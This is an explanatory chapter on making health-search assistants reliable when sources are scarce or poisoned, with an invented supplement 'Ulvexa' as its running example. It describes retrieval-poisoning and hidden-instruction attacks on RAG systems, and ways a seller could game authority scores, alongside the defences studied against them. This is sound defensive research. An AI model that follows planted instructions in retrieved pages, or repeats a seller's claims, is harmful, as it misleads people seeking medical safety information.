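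## Ranking sources by authority and evidence

An approved list either includes a small patient association or excludes it. Authority ranking keeps every page the search returns, but orders the pages by how trustworthy their sources are as well as by relevance. The association's page then comes below a hospital's page on the same subject, or first if no hospital has written one. The Ulvexa shop also stays in the results, so ranking helps the parent only if there is a better page to put above it.

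Relevance alone can't separate accurate pages from inaccurate ones. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of two documents, one placing Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and the other in Spain. Both are about where Everest is, so a search system that matches texts by meaning will score them about equally, and the developer has to score trust separately.

### Ways to score trust

Search engines were scoring trust long before assistants existed. PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine, treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if the page giving it has a high score itself:

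score(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ score(q)/links(q)

Here N is the total number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links on q. Spammers can inflate the score with a link farm, a group of sites that link to one another. TrustRank, which dates from 2004, makes this harder. It starts with a small set of pages that people have checked by hand and passes trust along links from those pages, so a link farm gains nothing unless a trusted page links into it. A seller can still get such a link by buying an expired web address that a hospital's site links to. Neither measure tests whether a page is correct, and a new page has no links yet even if it is accurate.

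Google also pays people to rate search results, and its guidelines hold health pages to an especially high standard. Raters consider the author's experience and expertise, the site's reputation and whether the page deserves trust. Google uses the ratings to evaluate changes to its ranking, not to move individual pages. *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (2021) turned similar criteria, from a checklist for the quality of health news, into an automatic score. But a page with an invented doctor's biography and a long reference list could fool a hurried rater or a classifier.

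Labels for whole websites or types of source take less work, but they miss new sites and exceptions within a site. They can also be too coarse, since a single "peer-reviewed" label puts a review of forty trials at the same rank as a report on one patient.

Medical researchers usually rank evidence by study design, with systematic reviews of randomised trials first, then single trials, then studies that follow patients without assigning treatments, and then case reports. But anyone can call a paper a randomised trial, as the bixonimania hoaxers did, and a real trial may be too small or too badly run to give reliable results. The ranking is also more useful for judging whether a treatment works than for identifying rare side effects, which case reports often reveal first.

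Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, score a page by its agreement with the medical literature, whoever published it. Their system searches PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and a language model writes a short reference answer from the ten most relevant sentences. The system then measures how far each web page supports the reference answer (its stance) and how similar the two texts are:

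total = 0.45 × relevance + 0.55 × (0.65 × stance + 0.35 × similarity)

Stance makes up only about 36% of the total score (0.55 × 0.65). Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. A page that is fully on topic and shares the reference answer's vocabulary (relevance 1, similarity 0.9) but doesn't support that answer at all scores 0.62. A page that fully supports the answer in a patient's own words (relevance 0.3, similarity 0.6) scores 0.61, so the unsupportive page wrongly ranks first.

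The reference answer can also be weak. For the question "can 5g antennas cause covid 19", most of the ten sentences were about telecommunications and sensors. One apparently came from a survey of reasons for refusing vaccination, and it reported no statistically significant difference between people's answers. The language model turned this into a statement that no statistically significant evidence links 5G to the pandemic. The conclusion is right, but the cited sentence doesn't support it. The archive contains nothing about Ulvexa, so the reference answer would have to come from sentences that are just as far off topic. When the literature is wrong, as the Cureus article about bixonimania was, pages that repeat the error can receive higher scores.

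### A combined score, and why it needs a minimum

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of score is to multiply them, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) do in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their authority weights, which they set by judgement, are 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages.

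The table applies the weights to two invented searches, one about the vitamin K injection and one about Ulvexa. Suppose Ulvexa has been on sale for a year, and resellers and automated review sites have copied the seller's text. To keep the arithmetic simple, relevance is the same at each position in both searches.

| Old position | Relevance | Vitamin K page | Score | New position | Ulvexa page | Score | New position |
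|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Campaign blog | 0.460 | 4 | Seller's FAQ | 0.322 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Forum thread | 0.360 | 7 | Seller's shop | 0.315 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.88 | Shop selling vitamin drops | 0.308 | 8 | Seller's blog | 0.440 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.86 | Second campaign blog | 0.430 | 5 | Forum thread | 0.344 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.84 | Newspaper article | 0.630 | 2 | Reseller | 0.294 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.80 | Government health agency | 0.720 | 1 | Reseller | 0.280 | 7 |
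| 7 | 0.78 | Charity's report | 0.546 | 3 | Forum thread | 0.312 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.75 | Parenting blog | 0.375 | 6 | AI-generated review | 0.225 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.72 | Forum thread | 0.288 | 9 | Reseller | 0.252 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.70 | AI-generated article | 0.210 | 10 | AI-generated review | 0.210 | 10 |

In the vitamin K search, the health agency's page rises from sixth to first, but in the Ulvexa search, the seller's blog replaces the seller's FAQ at the top, which doesn't help the parent.

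The top page in a search can still have a low score, because ranking only compares it with the other nine. The developer therefore also needs a minimum score. A minimum of 0.6 would keep the agency's page and the newspaper article in the first search and nothing in the second. A minimum score would also help with well-covered questions, because a model usually reads several pages, and Amirshahi and colleagues found that misleading pages can make its answers much less accurate.

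A minimum for the combined score isn't enough, because high authority can make up for poor relevance. The health agency's general page on giving supplements to children might have a relevance of 0.70 for the Ulvexa question. Its combined score would be 0.63, which passes, although the page doesn't mention Ulvexa. It is safer to set a minimum for authority and check separately that the page answers the question. A language model can make that check by reading only that page and replying "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. To choose the minimum for authority, the developer can take questions with known good pages, find the highest value that keeps most of those pages, and count the bad pages that still get through.

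### Rerankers tested on health questions

A reranker reorders the pages that a search has found. In *Vera*, Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that rerankers trained on standard relevance data could promote harmful health pages. They added a model that predicts whether a page is helpful or harmful. In the 2020 TREC health track, their best run beat the second-best by 19.2 points, or 68%. The system relied on World Health Organization data and other verified information, according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer scientists create new search systems to limit COVID-19 misinformation*.

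However, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues point out that Vera needs both the question and its correct answer to sort the pages. In a data void, nobody has an answer to supply. Vera's developers also worked on predicting the answer, and NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* include a run that used only the question. That run was right on 68% of 50 questions. It predicted "yes" for 84% of the questions where that was correct, but also for 48% of those where the answer was "no". A reranker that relied on these predictions would promote the harmful pages for nearly half of the "no" questions. The scores behind the predictions were better than these error rates suggest, since a "yes" question outscored a "no" question about 82% of the time. A stricter cut-off for "yes" would probably have avoided some of the errors.

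Promoting helpful pages and demoting harmful ones are separate tasks. TREC scores each ranking twice, by how closely it resembles an ideal list of helpful pages and how closely it resembles a list of harmful ones. According to *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), the run with the best helpful score, 0.203, had a harmful score of about 0.17. Another run cut the harmful score to about 0.02, but its helpful score was only 0.006, so it had also lost nearly everything useful. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes runs that reranked pages by credibility and predicted misinformation. They all did better than the median on helpfulness but worse on harmfulness.

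Upadhyay and Viviani tested their system on the 2020 TREC pages and on web pages from CLEF eHealth, a European evaluation of health search. They used GPT-3, Llama 3 and Falcon-40B to write the reference answers, and Llama 3 did best. The table gives their combined measure of relevance and credibility for the top ten results.

| Ranking method | CLEF | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword relevance only | 0.078 | 0.105 |
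| Best earlier method, without a language model's reference answer | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| With Llama 3's reference answer | 0.153 | 0.160 |

The method improved on the best earlier one by 18% on CLEF and 19% on TREC. Because the measure combines relevance and credibility, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from credibility. The team also didn't test whether an assistant gave better answers after reading the ranked pages.

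Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their multiplication formula by running ten questions against 120 health documents, ten of which were false. The share of on-topic pages in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. Across all ten questions, the number of false pages in those 50 places fell only from 16 to 14, and for two questions it rose. The small drop is surprising, because a user-generated page would have to be 2.25 times as relevant as a government page to outrank it (0.90 / 0.40). Perhaps the 15 candidates for each question included too few good pages to fill the top five. With ten questions, the experiment is only a rough guide.

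False pages with a more respectable source label were harder to suppress. The researchers also tried raising a page's authority score according to the authority of the three documents most similar to it, which could make the problem worse. If those three documents were government pages with an authority of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.8, an AI-generated page's score would rise from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.516. The government pages' scores can't rise above 1.00, so their advantage would shrink from threefold to less than twofold. A seller could exploit this by imitating the text of official pages, although the adjustment had little effect in the experiment.

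### Telling the model which pages to trust

A reranker's scores can also go to the model that writes the answer. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes credibility-aware generation, in which the model receives a credibility level with each document and learns to take it into account.

*CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility without hand-made labels and gives the estimates to the model in one of two ways. If developers can reach the model only through prompts, CrEst adds the words "low", "medium" or "high" credibility to each document. If the model is open, CrEst can change the attention mask, which controls how much each document's text influences the answer. The second method depends less on the model acting on credibility information, which helps because some models can identify the more reliable source but hardly act on it, as the invented disputes described earlier showed. Developers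 who put credibility labels in the prompt should therefore test them on the exact model that will write the answers.

A score for a whole document can hide a single false statement, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise good leaflet. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model rates each statement's credibility in advance. For each question, the system selects statements that are both credible and relevant, then links them into a chain of reasoning. The researchers added false material to the documents and tested the system on three sets of questions that require several steps. It outperformed existing methods, but the questions weren't specifically about health.

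For Ulvexa, the rating model would have to judge a statement such as "Ulvexa, is safe for, children" without having learned anything about Ulvexa. It might give the claim a low score because it is unfamiliar, but it might then give a true new finding a low score for the same reason.

### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't need trust scores. The model answers the question from each page separately, or replies "I don't know", and the system then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For short written answers, one version counts keywords across the answers, keeps the common ones and has the model write a final answer from those alone. A bad page can corrupt the answer based on it but can't affect how the model reads the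 other pages.

This makes it possible to guarantee that a few bad pages won't change the answer. Suppose a search returns ten pages, two of them bad, and the other eight produce six votes for "no", one for "yes" and one for "I don't know". Even if both bad pages produce votes for "yes", "no" wins by six votes to three, whatever text the attacker wrote. In general, bad pages cannot change the result if the winning margin among the other pages is larger than the number of bad pages.

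The team tested the method mainly with ten pages, one of them bad, using Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It could guarantee a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The success rate of actual attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG. With five bad pages out of ten, the method could not guarantee a correct answer to any question.

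*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but uses the answers to choose which pages to keep. The system drops pages that produce "I don't know", and a second model checks every pair of the remaining answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The first model writes the final answer from the chosen group.

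If at most a fifth of the pages are bad (two in ten) and the contradiction checker makes few errors, the chance that a bad page survives shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. With a perfect checker, the method would tolerate any minority of bad pages, or up to four in ten. When the researchers hid an instruction in the top-ranked of ten pages, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about recent news was 70% with the defence and 49% without it. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy by one point, from 77% to 76%.

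The newest methods represent texts as points in space and measure agreement geometrically. *PRA-RAG* (2026) finds a centre surrounded by a majority of the points and combines passages around it. With Vicuna-7B and 20% of passages poisoned, it was 68% accurate on one collection of search questions, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose points lie far from the rest. It has a guarantee that holds only if most of the documents are not poisoned.

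### One page, or several pages by one author

All these guarantees assume that useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones, and a data void breaks that assumption. Xiang and colleagues note that without such a majority, even a person couldn't give an accurate answer from the pages alone. If the Ulvexa shop's page is the only one, it wins the vote and also counts as the largest group of pages without contradictions.

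RobustRAG's keyword filter stops providing protection when few pages are available. For short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least min(0.2*n*, 3) of the *n* answers. With ten answers, the minimum is two, so the filter removes a claim that comes from only one page. With five or fewer, the minimum is one or less, so every keyword survives. Xiang and colleagues lower the minimum deliberately because the filter might otherwise leave nothing to write an answer from.

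Several pages by the same author are a bigger problem than one. Suppose a poisons centre publishes a warning that Ulvexa contains an ingredient unsafe for young children, and a search returns it with three pages by the seller. The seller's pages contradict the warning but agree with one another, so they form the largest consistent group, and ReliabilityRAG would discard the only reliable page. RAGSentinel might do the same if the warning's text looked like the outlier.

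Shen and colleagues suggest choosing the group with the greatest total reliability instead of the largest number of pages. With the weights from the ranking example, the seller would still win, because its shop, FAQ and blog total 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.50 = 1.20, while the poisons centre has 0.90 if it is a government body. Giving each owner one vote works, because the seller then has at most 0.50. RobustRAG already lets developers group several pages and get a single answer from them. It groups pages with neighbouring ranks, but a developer could group them by owner instead.

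The system would have to detect that the shop and the blog have the same owner, despite their different web addresses. Shared text, contact details and payment accounts can help, but a careful seller could disguise all of them. Even when the system identifies owners correctly, it should treat agreement as confirmation only when it comes from at least two independent owners.

Shen and colleagues also assume that attackers find it hard to reach the top of the search results. This is reasonable for a popular subject, but the Ulvexa seller reaches the top without competition. In a version of their method for 50 pages, which samples higher-ranked pages more often, a bad page made the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first and 0.8% when it ranked last.

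### Large institutions and new findings

Ranking by type of source gives a government page a weight of 0.90 and a patient's blog 0.50, regardless of the quality of their content. This favours large institutions and can hide sound new findings, which may first come from a small journal or a patient group. Counting links and citations makes the problem worse because new findings take time to accumulate them.

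A minimum score does more harm here than the ranking. In the vitamin K example, the charity's report stays in third place when the system only reorders the pages, but a minimum combined score of 0.6 removes it. For a rare disease, a report like that could be the only useful page.

One answer to this objection is to rank pages by their evidence instead of their publisher's reputation. Upadhyay and Viviani's score doesn't depend on who published a page, so an accurate blog can outrank an agency. The score might also have lowered the ranking of the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism, which contradicts decades of research. But agreement with the literature is a poor test of new findings, because a sound new result can also contradict earlier research.

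Javadi and colleagues choose medical abstracts in a way that reduces the disadvantage of newer papers. They take the most-cited abstract from each of several publication years in turn, so a recent paper competes only with others from the same year. Their ranking formula also gives later years a bonus. Both methods help recent papers get selected, though these papers aren't necessarily better.

Ranking sources by study design is fairer than ranking them by authority, because a well-run trial by an unknown team can get full credit on the day it appears. Someone first has to confirm that the trial took place, for example by finding an entry in a public trial register that predates the results. An assistant can then report the finding as the result of a single trial, alongside the older evidence.

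For claims about whether a treatment works, a developer should probably require pages to meet a minimum standard based on their evidence and whether the author is traceable, and use the publisher's reputation only to order pages with similar evidence. This takes more work than looking up a source type, since a person or program has to read each page. It would let in a small association's page if the page cites a sound trial, and keep out a famous clinic's page that offers only testimonials.

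## Deciding when to warn the user or decline to answer

If no page about Ulvexa meets a minimum standard, the assistant still has to reply to the parent. The table lists five possible replies to the question "Is Ulvexa safe for my four-year-old?".

| Response | Draft |
|---|---|
| Answer with a specific warning | "The company that sells Ulvexa calls it gentle enough for toddlers. The same company wrote every page I found about it, and I found no independent check of what it contains." |
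| Report only that nothing reliable turned up | "I found no reliable source on whether Ulvexa is safe for children." |
| Give nearby established facts | "I found nothing reliable about Ulvexa itself. In the United States, companies can sell supplements without the approval that medicines need, so being on sale doesn't show that a product is safe for a child." |
| Refer to a clinician | "Please ask a pharmacist or your child's doctor to read the ingredient list first. If your child has already taken some and seems unwell, call a poisons centre or the emergency services now." |
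| Show plain results | No written answer, only links to the shop, the FAQ, the blog and the forum thread, with a label naming the seller as the owner of the first three. |

The first draft has its sentences in the wrong order, because a parent who stops after the first one will have seen only the advertisement's claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a real case in which Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

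The second draft is accurate, but a parent could take it to mean that Ulvexa has no known problems. Giving the reason for a refusal helps. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to pick this reason before the language model writes the refusal. Its refusals distinguish between a topic that is missing from the collection and one that is present without the information needed. For Ulvexa, an assistant that searches the web needs another reason, which is that the seller wrote all the pages on the subject.

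When sources disagree, the assistant should at least tell the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, counts this as a proper way to abstain and counts silently picking one source as a failure. But if a poisons centre had warned about Ulvexa, saying only that sources disagree would present the seller and the centre as equally credible. The reply should name both and mention that the seller makes money from the product.

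Showing plain search results keeps the assistant from repeating the seller's claims itself, but still directs the parent to the seller's shop. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false state propaganda. Compared with ordinary search results, the chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often, and the AI summaries on search pages left it unchallenged more often. NPR failed a page of results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one good link passed. A search for Ulvexa wouldn't return any good links. Plain results are a better choice when good pages exist but the assistant summarises them badly.

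For Ulvexa, the assistant would probably do best to tell the user that it found no independent information, that the seller wrote the pages it did find, that supplements don't need approval, and that a pharmacist can read the label.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Let P(wrong) be the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong, c_wrong the cost of giving a wrong answer, and c_refuse the cost of withholding a right one. The expected costs are:

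answering: P(wrong) × c_wrong

declining: (1 − P(wrong)) × c_refuse

Answering is better when the first cost is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the rule:

answer only if P(wrong) < c_refuse / (c_wrong + c_refuse)

If a wrong answer does 9 units of harm and withholding a right one does 1, the assistant should decline when its chance of error is above a limit of 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1. At a 5% chance of error, the expected harm is 0.45 from answering and 0.95 from declining, so the assistant should answer. At 20%, the expected harm is 1.8 from answering and 0.8 from declining, so the assistant should decline. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two harms. A question about a child's dose might justify a ratio of 99 to 1, which gives a limit of 0.01, while for a question about pillows the harms might be equal, which gives a limit of 0.5.

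The rule assumes that declining does no harm when the answer would have been wrong. This understates the harm, because the parent may read the shop's page instead. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the related point that researchers have to judge a refusal together with the decision someone else makes after it. The wording of a refusal therefore affects whether refusing is the right decision. Suppose a parent who gets a bare refusal has a 40% chance of ending up with the wrong idea anyway. The expected harm of declining is then 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and even an answer with a 35% chance of error would do less harm. If a referral to a pharmacist cuts that 40% to 10%, the expected harm of declining falls to 0.9, and the highest acceptable chance of error for an answer is again 10%.

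A warning can also raise the limit. If it halves the harm of a wrong answer, from 9 to 4.5, the limit becomes 1 / 5.5, or about 0.18. If readers ignore the warning, the limit stays at 0.1.

### Why the probability is hard to estimate in a void

A developer can estimate P(wrong) by asking the assistant questions with known answers and counting the errors, but known answers are scarcest in data voids. An average over all questions can also be badly misleading. If an assistant is wrong on 5% of 900 everyday questions and 55% of 100 obscure ones, its overall error rate is 10%, and a developer who sees only that figure can't tell that the assistant should decline most of the obscure questions.

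Testing the obscure questions separately takes a lot of expert work, because someone has to establish the correct answer to each one independently of the web. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, a tester needs at least 29 questions answered without an error, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 1%, the tester needs at least 299.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites research in which models' stated confidence was not a reliable signal. Asking several times and checking whether the answers agree doesn't help much either. *Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that a model can be confident and consistent while answering from memory instead of from the evidence it was given. With Ulvexa, the model can instead follow the evidence faithfully and give the same answer every time because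 one company wrote all of that evidence.

The assistant can be much surer of some statements than of others. It can't estimate the chance that "Ulvexa is safe" is wrong, but it can check whether the pages it found share an owner. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to each statement instead of to the whole question, and to give the parent the statements that pass.

### Whether the retrieved pages are enough

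*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether retrieved text contains enough information to answer a question. Text is sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

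The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an assistant can run it on live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 cases.

However, the definition deliberately allows sufficient text to contain a wrong answer. The health agency's general page on supplements would correctly fail the test for Ulvexa, but the seller's FAQ would pass, because "gentle enough for toddlers" is a plausible answer to the parent's question. A developer therefore has to remove the unreliable pages before testing whether the rest are sufficient, or the seller's claim would be enough for the search results to pass.

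#### Models that answer anyway

Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Retrieved text made the larger models decline to answer less often.

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

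Some of this drop is welcome, because the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined. They still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient text. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess would be right half the time. Many health questions are yes-or-no, so a short run of right answers is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

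Joren and colleagues conclude that an assistant shouldn't decline just because the text is insufficient, since it would lose those right answers. Whether that is the best policy depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer. Even a model that answered 62% of the questions correctly would meet a limit of 0.1 only if it answered fewer than 7% wrongly and declined the other 31%, and the models were not nearly that cautious. For questions about a child's medicine, declining whenever the reliable pages are insufficient looks like the better policy, at least with models like these. For low-risk questions, it would lose too many right answers.

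Their own method combines the sufficiency test with the model's confidence in its answer. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the developer sets the cut-off for declining to answer. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the proportion of given answers that were right by up to 10%, though it made no difference for Gemma on one set of questions. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

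#### More recent tests

The models in that study are two years old, but newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports the results of the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in automated fact-checking. No system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims where the right verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", the two verdicts that matter most in a data void.

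*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports more encouraging results on scientific claims and questions. Across model families, declining when confidence was low greatly reduced errors while the system still answered a fair share of the questions. Confidence may therefore help an assistant decide which questions to answer when evidence exists, even if it fails for Ulvexa. The paper also criticizes the way researchers score models, because a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal rewards guessing. Developers can avoid this by scoring their assistant with the same penalties that they use in the decision rule.

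Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model declines to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested this with four open models. When the retrieved evidence was neutral, an earlier confident answer from the assistant cut Gemma's rate of declining by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss's by 6.7. A user who insisted on a claim raised the rate by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. That rise may be partly an artefact, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim and the researchers counted "I can't confirm that" as declining. Nemotron hardly ever declined under any condition.

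The effect of an earlier confident answer is more worrying for health. If a parent has already been told that Ulvexa is fine and asks again, the assistant may be less likely to say that there is no evidence. A test set should include repeat questions like this.

### How companies have limited health answers

Google's *AI Overviews*, a company blog post from May 2024, used the term "data void" to explain one of the product's best-known mistakes. Someone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that practically nobody had asked before. Little serious writing existed on the subject, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The AI Overview relied on that article and linked to it.

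In the same post, Google said it builds AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support. That safeguard caused the error on the rocks question. Google announced more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire and potentially misleading user-generated content, and restrictions on queries for which the summaries had not proved helpful. For health, it mentioned only "additional triggering refinements", meaning changes to when a summary appears. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, but that figure doesn't measure how many summaries are wrong.

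Whatever the refinements were, nearly all the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues asked in September 2026 still produced an AI Overview.

#### The liver-test summaries

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared their results with those numbers and concluded that they were healthy. Google then removed the summaries for two searches, one asking for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and the other using the term "liver function tests".

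After Google removed some AI Overviews for medical searches, the British Liver Trust found that reworded searches such as "lft reference range" still brought up a summary, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). "LFT" is the ordinary abbreviation for a liver function test, and a patient might copy it from a lab report. Google had written in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but the visible result here was much the same as if it had. A developer who withdraws an answer should retest the question with lay terms, abbreviations and misspellings.

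Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that the two original searches now led to short excerpts from ordinary results. These excerpts can leave out the same context. Hu and colleagues found that only 7.2% of featured snippets advised consulting a professional or gave a similar caution, a lower share than for AI Overviews.

Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. That may well be true of each number, but the harm came from what the summary left out, so a developer who estimates P(wrong) has to count a dangerous omission as a wrong answer. Liver tests are also a well-covered subject, so this case wasn't a data void.

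Agnoli and colleagues want Google to go further and switch off AI Overviews, or refer people to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. Their results support this better for complexity than for risk. The summaries scored 76.7% for accuracy and completeness on the simplest questions and 35.7% on the most complex. But they scored higher on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones (52.4% against 26.7%), mainly because they were good at directing people to help in an emergency. Switching off every summary on a risky subject would remove that advice. A fixed emergency message could replace it, provided the assistant still detected the emergency.

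According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, archived in December 2024, users can't turn off these summaries but can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

#### Fewer refusals as search arrived

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten leading AI tools handled false claims in the news in August 2024 and August 2025. Chatbots adopted live web search between those dates.

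| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to respond | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated a false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard presents this as a decline in quality, but the share of answers that repeated nothing false (the last row) also rose. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and answers that repeated nothing false rose by 14. Whether the change was good depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal. If each counts as 1 unit of harm, the total per 100 prompts fell from 49 to 35. If a false answer counts as 9, as in the earlier example, the total rose from 193 to 315. For health questions with serious consequences, the older chatbots, which refused more often, would have been the safer choice, assuming that the same pattern holds outside the news.

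Chatbots did better in NPR's newer test, debunking about three-quarters of the false narratives, though the questions and scoring were different. NPR also cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, but as with the liver tests, this fixes only the reported examples.

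### Whether readers take notice of warnings

A warning would have to overcome people's tendency to accept the answer in a summary. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions less accurately when the AI Overview they saw contained an incorrect answer, and they opened few of its source pages.

The standard warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't seem to make people rely less on misleading text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), Americans read a misleading article, largely written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics. In the first experiment, with 603 people, some then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They relied on the article's claims about as much as people who saw no disclaimer. A longer explanation of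 why AI can mislead, placed before the article, lowered people's trust in AI in general but didn't significantly change how much they relied on this article.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, a 77-word correction did reduce reliance. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined the criticisms of the theory. Together, the correction and the longer explanation lowered reliance to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from that of people who had never read the misleading article.

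An assistant in a data void can't correct a claim that nobody has checked, but it can still be specific about the source. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier research in which pointing out a source's conflict of interest reduced people's reliance on its misinformation. For example, the assistant could say, "The company that sells Ulvexa wrote every page I found," which requires no medical knowledge.

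Hedged language is a poor substitute for warning the user or declining to answer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate how confident a chatbot sounded, on a seven-point scale, in 15 replies about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes. Replies written to sound tentative averaged 4.98, and those written to sound confident averaged 4.87. One inaccurate reply suggested that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 35.7% of participants thought it was accurate despite the "probably".

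Generic disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether the participants would seek a second opinion. The experiment can't show that disclaimers fail, because it wasn't randomised and the replies also differed in many other ways. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that are specific to the symptom and tell the user what to do, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain.

Fewer studies have examined where to place a warning. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found no significant difference between a banner at the top, small print at the end and bold print at the end. Some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the ratings are a poor measure of the disclaimer's influence.

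Warnings can work in other settings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on AI-generated social media posts lowered belief in their claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. The labels also made people slightly less likely to say they would look for more information. That side effect would be bad for a parent wondering about Ulvexa, which is another reason to end a warning with a step the user can take.

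Many chatbots have stopped giving medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Generic disclaimers seem to achieve little, so restoring them everywhere would be a weak remedy.

### What too much caution costs

A warning on every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are poorly supported. For example, if 50 of an assistant's 1,000 health answers rest on thin evidence and all 1,000 carry the same warning, an answer with a warning has a 5% chance of being one of the 50. If the assistant instead flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the others (about 48), the chance is about 45%, which makes the warning worth reading.

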